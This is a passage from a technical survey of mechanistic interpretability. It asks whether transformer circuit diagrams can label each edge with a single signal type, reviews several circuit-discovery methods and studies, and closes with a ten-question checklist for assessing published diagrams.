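Random vectors had almost the same effect as the matched activations. The change of sign is real, but the patch doesn't isolate duplication, because it replaces everything at S2, including the name's identity. The random control doesn't rule out duplication either, since a random vector also erases the duplication signal.

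Dahiya and Blondin found a more specific cause for part of the early error. They selected 21 of the model's 144 heads whose outputs at END strengthened the preference for the wrong name. When they replaced those outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the logit difference rose by 0.804. When they instead replaced only the values these heads read at S1 with values from the other name, the heads' support moved to that name. The heads were copying a name's identity, which is a different signal from whether the name is a repeat.

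At that stage, L8H9, the head that later suppresses the repeated name, gave S2 less than 1% of its attention, compared with 93% at the end of training. Dahiya and Blondin then put L8H9's final weights into the early model. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to 0.849, about 35% of the way to its final value. The early model's activations must therefore already have contained information that L8H9 had not yet learned to use. This is much stronger evidence of an unused signal than the probe result, because a component of the real model could use the information.

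### Different edges can do the same job

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether circuits for different kinds of prompt use different signals when their edges differ. It used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word that had followed the same five words earlier in the prompt. The words were grouped into four bands by how common they were in the training data, and the prompts used words from one band or a mixture of all four.

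The study traced each circuit with ACDC, an automated method that tests edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the model's predictions. Three runs for each model and set of words gave 75 circuits.

In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits for different sets of words shared an average of 36.6% of the edges that appeared in either, compared with 38.5% for two circuits for the same set. The choice of words had a small but statistically reliable effect, but most of the variation came from repeating the procedure on new prompts.

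The next test was whether edges found for only one set of words helped only on that set. In Pythia-1.4b, they helped almost as much on the other sets. Adding them to the edges common to all five sets raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own set and by 0.733 on the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 0.010. In the four larger models, the edges found for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the common edges lacked.

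Interchange tests gave a similar result. The study replaced the residual stream at the last token with the stream from a prompt in another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output matched the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence for a single computation than it appears, because the best results came from late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m, where the stream may already contain the answer. Two different computations could pass this test if they wrote their answers in the same form.

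The transfer results are more convincing, especially because the study checked that its method could detect a real difference. It trained ten small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six, separate ablations confirmed that the copying rule relied on attention heads and the memorised rule on MLPs. In those six, edges found only for one rule did not help with the other.

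The test must also keep only the selected edges. Many studies keep everything a component sends out if at least one of its edges is in the circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, this rule raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five sets by 0.85, enough to hide how poorly those edges do on their own.

Different edges do not prove different signals, so an investigator should first run each circuit on the other circuit's prompts. Franco and colleagues did not do this for the IOI circuits they grouped by name order and language, so some of the differences between those groups may not affect the model's output. Even if a circuit works on the other's prompts, this does not show that each of its edges carries only one signal. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did not look at features inside components, so a shared edge could still carry several signals for every set of words.

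### Compensation after an ablation

Different sets of edges can do the same job partly because models often have more than one route to an answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* connects this to the Hydra effect, which McGrath and colleagues described in 2023. When a researcher ablates an important head, other heads may contribute more and replace much of what the ablated head did. The Backup Name Movers in GPT-2 small are an example.

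Compensation can make a signal that the model uses look unused, or make separate signals look redundant. Suppose removing signal A lowers the logit difference by 1, removing B also lowers it by 1, and backup heads restore 80% of any loss beyond 1. Removing both would lower it by 2 without the backup heads, but they restore 0.8, so it falls by only 1.2. B therefore seems to add little to the output once A is gone, even though the component that reads the two signals uses them independently.

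Measuring the reader's attention scores avoids this problem, because the backup heads respond only later. To measure the effect on the answer as well, the investigator can run each patch twice, once normally and once with the backup heads frozen at their original outputs. The difference between the two runs shows how much those heads compensate.

A small effect on accuracy can have other causes, though. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of L8H9 in the fully trained Pythia-160M, the logit difference fell by 2.66, or about 70%, but the model still chose the right name 78% of the time. Other heads may have increased their contributions, or they may already have been contributing enough. Comparing their outputs before and after the replacement would show which happened.

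## Whether a circuit can be drawn with one signal type per edge

A circuit graph with labeled edges is a typed wiring diagram only if the labels meet three requirements.

A label should let readers predict what happens when the signal changes. Suppose the edge from L8H6 to L9H9 in GPT-2 small is labeled "position of the repeated name". Changing that position should then change L9H9's attention in the direction the label implies, and by roughly the right amount. The label should also account for most of the signal, so changing the rest of the prompt while keeping the position the same should make little difference to what L9H9 receives from L8H6. The diagram should specify the inputs for which these conditions hold.

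With a balanced set of prompts, the share of the variance reaching the reader that a label leaves unexplained is one minus the share it explains. A small unexplained share doesn't show that one label is enough, because it can include a signal with a large effect, like the token signal in the six-way IOI experiment. A diagram should therefore also give the largest effect that each label misses.

### Drawing several edges in place of one

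Researchers usually split an edge that carries several signals into parallel edges between the same two components, one for each signal. With enough parallel edges, almost any circuit can be drawn with one signal type per edge, since in the limit each edge carries a single number. The difficulty is finding such a diagram that is small enough to read and whose labels still pass the tests.

GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible query, key and value connections between heads in different layers. Splitting each into 64 directions gives about 1.8 million, and giving each token of a 15-token prompt its own copy gives about 27 million. Most would do almost nothing on a given prompt, but ACC++, which counts each writer and direction separately, still kept an average of 154 edges per IOI sentence.

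Parallel edges also can't represent every kind of signal. Their contributions add up at the reader, so they can't reproduce an interaction between signals. The diagram for Gibson and colleagues' memorising model, for example, would need a single edge labelled "pair of states". If the reader can't separate two overlapping signals, each parallel edge will carry some of the other's signal, and predictions based on its label will be wrong.

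Researchers have therefore looked for better units than whole heads and MLPs, in the hope that the edges between them will be simpler.

### A separate edge for each token position

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* scores the edges at each token position separately. For an edge from writer $u$ to reader $v$ at the same position, the score is

$$g = (z_u^{*} - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v M$$

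Here $z_u$ is the writer's output on the original prompt, $z_u^{*}$ is its output on a counterfactual prompt, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of a measure $M$, such as the logit difference, with respect to the reader's input. For an edge between positions, the method replaces one query, key or value, recomputes the head's output, and multiplies the change in that output by the gradient of $M$ with respect to it. The head's attention can therefore change, but the method treats everything after the head as linear. All the nodes are the model's own components, so there are no error terms, but the scores are approximations.

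Pooling scores across positions can hide important edges. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the study ranked the edges with and without such cancellation. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings made with the same method on different subsets of the data. Pooling can also let an edge with small effects at many positions outrank one with a large effect at a single position. A comparison designed to detect this showed a difference of 17.5%.

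Splitting edges by position creates many more candidate edges, but the final circuit can be smaller, because a circuit that ignores position has to include an edge at every position or at none. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary circuits and were about as faithful.

When prompts vary in length, the method uses a schema, which divides each prompt into spans that have the same role across prompts. For example, "War" and "Black Plague" might both be the subject of a sentence about dates. The method adds up the edge scores within each span and averages the sums over the prompts. Schemas written and applied by a language model gave circuits about as faithful as those from human-designed schemas.

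This method's scores measure only importance, so it neither finds nor imposes a single signal type. It separates signals only if they travel at different positions. All twelve edges from the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers' queries are at END, so the method would not separate their position and token signals. The choice of spans can also hide a signal. If the spans are "indirect object" and "subject", the average mixes prompts where the indirect object comes first with prompts where it comes second.

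### Features as nodes

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used features as nodes instead of heads and MLPs. They trained a cross-layer transcoder for each of two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer model called 18L. The transcoder replaces the MLPs with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

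The resulting attribution graph describes one prompt. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the first feature and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes to the second, including those through attention heads. To make these routes linear, Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns and the layer normalisation divisors at their values on that prompt. Anything the transcoder fails to reproduce appears in the graph as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own. The largest transcoders had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for 18L and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

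An edge in this graph passes one number, the activation of its source feature, so it has one signal type if that feature has one meaning. The method assumes this, but features don't always have one meaning. For a prompt about Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

A graph needs many nodes to cover most of the computation. The table gives figures for a single prompt that asks for an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features in the graph rather than from errors or pruned features.

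| Nodes in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

### Pairs of features that explain attention

Freezing the attention patterns leaves out an essential part of some circuits. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but the graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

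Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this explanation. They used sparse autoencoders to write the stream at each position as a sum of features $f_m$ with activations $a_{im}$, plus a bias and an error. Substituting these sums into the attention score gives

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{m,n} a_{im}\, a_{jn}\; f_m^{\top} W_{QK} f_n + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

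Each term in the sum pairs one feature at the query position with one at the key position. To connect these pairs with the rest of the graph, Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge. This required features at every layer, so that no edge passes through a chain of heads. The drawback is that their edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt studied.

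In one prompt, two signals reach the same attention heads at the same time. The text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sue". Features for "Mary" in the query match features for "the token after Mary" in the key. Separately, features for "name of an aunt or uncle" in the query match those in the key. The cross pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little.

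The weak cross pairs are informative because the method did not force them to be weak. The four contributions form a two-by-two table with the matching pairs on the diagonal. If the heads matched a single blended signal, the table would have rank one, so the product of the cross terms would equal the product of the diagonal terms. With diagonal terms of 3 and 3, for example, the cross terms would have to multiply to 9. The measured cross terms were small, so the heads must use at least two separate matches. Two parallel edges would represent this well, although Kamath and colleagues also saw other matches, including a general preference for names.

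However, the number of possible edges grows quickly with the number of active features. If 100 features are active at each of two tokens, a single head has 10,000 possible feature pairs. The sum also gives only the attention score, not the final attention weight.

In another case, the source features alone would give the wrong label. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases, features at "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, and no difference in these source features explains the change. However, different heads carry the edge in each case. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. Labelling the edge "banana" would omit whether the colour fits the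 fruit, which is the signal that decides the answer.

### Subcomponents of the weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each of which reads along one direction and writes along one. Unlike singular directions, these directions don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. The subcomponents are trained so that the model needs only a small set of them at each token, and its predictions stay nearly the same even when an adversary removes the most damaging combination of the others. An extra matrix holds any part of the weights that the subcomponents don't reproduce.

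In attention layer 1, query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 together produce most of the attention to recent tokens. Both are important on nearly every token (96.7% and 99.8%), and their contribution to the attention score is highest at short distances. The effect appears in several heads, including L1H1, which gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Subcomponent 316 was the only query subcomponent whose removal greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Removing the pair's contribution to the scores had the same effect across all the heads involved. A diagram drawn by head would show this interaction as several edges, while one drawn by subcomponent shows it as a single pair.

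Query subcomponent 316 also pairs with key subcomponent 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets and newlines. This pair makes heads attend to an earlier boundary in the text, such as the end of a sentence. The signal type therefore depends on the pair, and labeling the query subcomponent alone would be too vague. Layer 1 has 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, giving 720 possible pairs.

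Splitting the values that the heads copy can produce more edges than signal types. When the model predicts the closing bracket after "< u , v", eight value subcomponents in layer 1 carry information from the opening bracket. Some respond to many kinds of delimiter, and three seem to specialise in angled brackets. The eight edges may therefore carry only a few signal types.

To calculate an edge between two subcomponents, the method multiplies the first one's activation by its importance on that prompt and by the gradient of the second one's activation. It blocks the gradient through all other subcomponents so that only direct effects count. The model runs with nothing frozen, but a gradient at one prompt can be misleading if, for example, the softmax is nearly saturated. As with features, each edge gets one number, but that number may have more than one meaning. For example, on the path from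 "princess" to "her" in the sentence "The princess lost her crown", one subcomponent responds both to women's names and to some scientific text.

The same sentence shows how a small, readable graph can mislead. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A graph of six subcomponents raises this to 0.895 and seems to explain the prediction well. Some of the six carry the fact that a princess is female, and the others respond to the verb "lost", after which a pronoun is likely. But when an adversary in the study could choose which discarded subcomponents to put back, and how strongly, the probability fell below 0.0005. A graph of 150 subcomponents kept it at 0.443 under the same kind of test, so most of the 150 probably do something that the six-part explanation omits.

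### Edges in the weights that serve no function

An edge can also have a clear, accurate label and do nothing useful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and calculated the roughly 331 million direct weights between every pair of units, such as tokens, features and possible outputs. For the token "IN", the largest direct weight to an output supports "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse.

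This happens because all these units share a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. A useful connection between two units therefore also creates unwanted connections between others, which Turner and colleagues call interference weights. A diagram drawn from the weights alone could include an edge from "IN" to "utions" with a clear type.

Even edges with a strong effect can mislead when examined one at a time. One feature in this model responds to newlines in program code, and its largest positive weights come from token positions. Position also reaches it through the attention heads, and the two inputs almost exactly cancel. When one increased by 1, the other fell by about 0.99. A diagram would show two edges labelled "position", although their combined effect on the feature barely varies with position.

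Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss by only about 0.01 nats. Even so, Turner and colleagues estimated from a random sample that keeping 90% of the total benefit from helpful weights would take about 8 million edges (2.43% of all the weights), and keeping 99% would take about 45 million (13.6%). Either diagram would have more edges than the original model has parameters. They suspect that a better choice of units would help more than a better way of removing weights.

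### Diagrams that pool two mechanisms

Even with well-chosen units, a circuit may combine several mechanisms if the prompts used to find it involve several. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed prompts from two tasks in equal parts and looked for a single circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one mixture combined simple addition with entity binding, where the model has to track which object is in which box. Each circuit contained the top 5% of the model's edges. On the faithfulness scale below, 1 means the circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

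| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed prompts did well on both tasks, although neither task's own circuit worked on the other task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Across all task pairs, methods and models tested, including GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 88–99% of a mixed circuit's edges were in at least one of the two separate circuits.

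Much of this overlap follows from the method, because an edge's score on the mixed prompts is roughly the average of its scores on the two tasks. An edge near the top of the combined list will therefore usually be near the top for at least one task. The faithfulness scores are more worrying because they don't indicate that the circuit contains two mechanisms. The 28% of edges that the tasks share are the hardest to label with a signal type, since they could carry the same signal in both tasks or a different one in each.

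The same problem can arise within one task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, difficulty or subject matter of the prompts and tested 136 pairs of variants across the three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

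As a remedy, they grouped the prompts by each prompt's edge scores and found a separate circuit for each group. They treated the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, to be tested by checking whether each circuit works on the other groups. Signal types could similarly be shown in several small diagrams, each covering a narrower set of inputs, instead of one diagram whose labels are only sometimes right.

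### Writers that switch on for every reader

Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention*, argue that a standard transformer can't turn individual edges on and off. They describe the wiring at each token by a number $c_{ij}$ for every writer $i$ and reader $j$, which multiplies the fixed weights between them. In the standard design, which normalises the stream before each component reads it, these numbers always have the form

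$$c_{ij} = g_i\, g'_j$$

where $g_i$ depends only on the writer and $g'_j$ only on the reader. A head can effectively turn itself off by attending to a token with no useful information, but that turns it off for every reader at once.

Suppose a token needs writer A to reach reader X and writer B to reach reader Y, but A must not reach Y and B must not reach X. All four components have to be on, so if the fixed weights connect every pair, A also reaches Y and B also reaches X. The model could avoid this with spare heads that have different fixed weights, but Xiao and colleagues prove that it would need many of them. If there are two readers and each can take input from any combination of writers, each reader needs a number of heads that grows with the logarithm of the number of writers. With many readers, as in real models, each needs a number roughly proportional to the number of writers.

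The proof limits which edges can be on, but it doesn't show that each edge must carry several signals. A writer's output is a vector, and the fixed weights to one reader may filter out a direction that the weights to another reader pass. A could therefore write along a direction that only X reads, and Y would receive nothing even though the definition counts A and Y as connected. The channels that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 small suggest that models use direction this way. If a diagram includes an edge from an active writer to one reader, an investigator should check what the writer's other readers receive.

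Xiao and colleagues propose a different architecture, LoomFormer, in which each head selects which earlier heads to read from at every token. It stores the heads' outputs in a memory with a limited number of slots. They report that a version with 2.8 billion parameters matched or outperformed the standard Pythia-12B on a set of downstream tasks. An investigator could inspect the part of the wiring that such a model would compute for each token. But each connection would still carry a vector, which could contain several signals, and heads writing to the memory would interfere with each other if there were more active heads than slots.

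### The case for typed diagrams and the case against

The main argument for typed diagrams is that they allow predictions that an importance score can't, and some of these predictions have come true. To calculate "36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to work out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for either number's last digit, the last-digit path weakened and the size path stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the features for approximate size did the reverse. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. These tests changed groups of features rather than single edges and kept the attention patterns fixed, but they come close to the kind of prediction a typed diagram should allow.

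However, the labels are often less precise than they look. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 would suggest 92. Ameisen and colleagues also made many mistakes when they labelled arithmetic features from ordinary text. For instance, they labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually represented "6 plus 9 in the last digits". Both labels fit 36+59, but only the first fits 37+58. They found these mistakes by testing the features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which is impossible for most properties of language.

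Critics can also argue that "one type per edge" describes the method more than the model, because features and subcomponents pass a single number by design. On this view, the level of detail is partly arbitrary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. They would have to group several features by hand to get an edge labelled "say 'during'". Whole heads may be too coarse as nodes, because most heads in GPT-2 small seem to have several functions and few of their edges are likely to carry only one type of signal across ordinary text.

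Whether a circuit can be drawn with one signal type per edge depends largely on what the diagram is for. A diagram can predict the effect of one specific change if the relevant labels are right, and the addition circuit suggests that this is achievable. Claiming that nothing else passes along an edge is much harder, because the diagram must also leave very little unexplained. The 150-part graph for "her" was tested more strictly than the others discussed here, but it explains a single word in one sentence, and at least one of its parts has more than one meaning.

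### A checklist for published diagrams

1. Which model, prompts and units does the diagram cover, and do queries, keys and values have separate edges?
2. Did the researchers change the labelled signal on each edge, and did the reader respond as they had predicted?
3. With the labelled property held constant, how much can the reader's input still change, and what is the largest effect that the label misses?
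4. Could the method have found two types on one edge, or does it allow only one number per edge?
5. Which parts of the model did the researchers freeze, and how much of the computation is in error nodes or leftover weights?
6. Who or what wrote the labels, and did anyone test them on prompts where two plausible labels disagree?
7. If the edges come from the weights, do they affect the output on real text, and do any with the same label cancel each other out?
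8. Does the circuit work on each kind of prompt separately, and do circuits found on one kind work on the others?
9. Does the circuit still give the right answer when a tester puts back the discarded parts in the worst combination?
10. How many edges did the full graph have before pruning, and how many did the researchers group or remove by hand?
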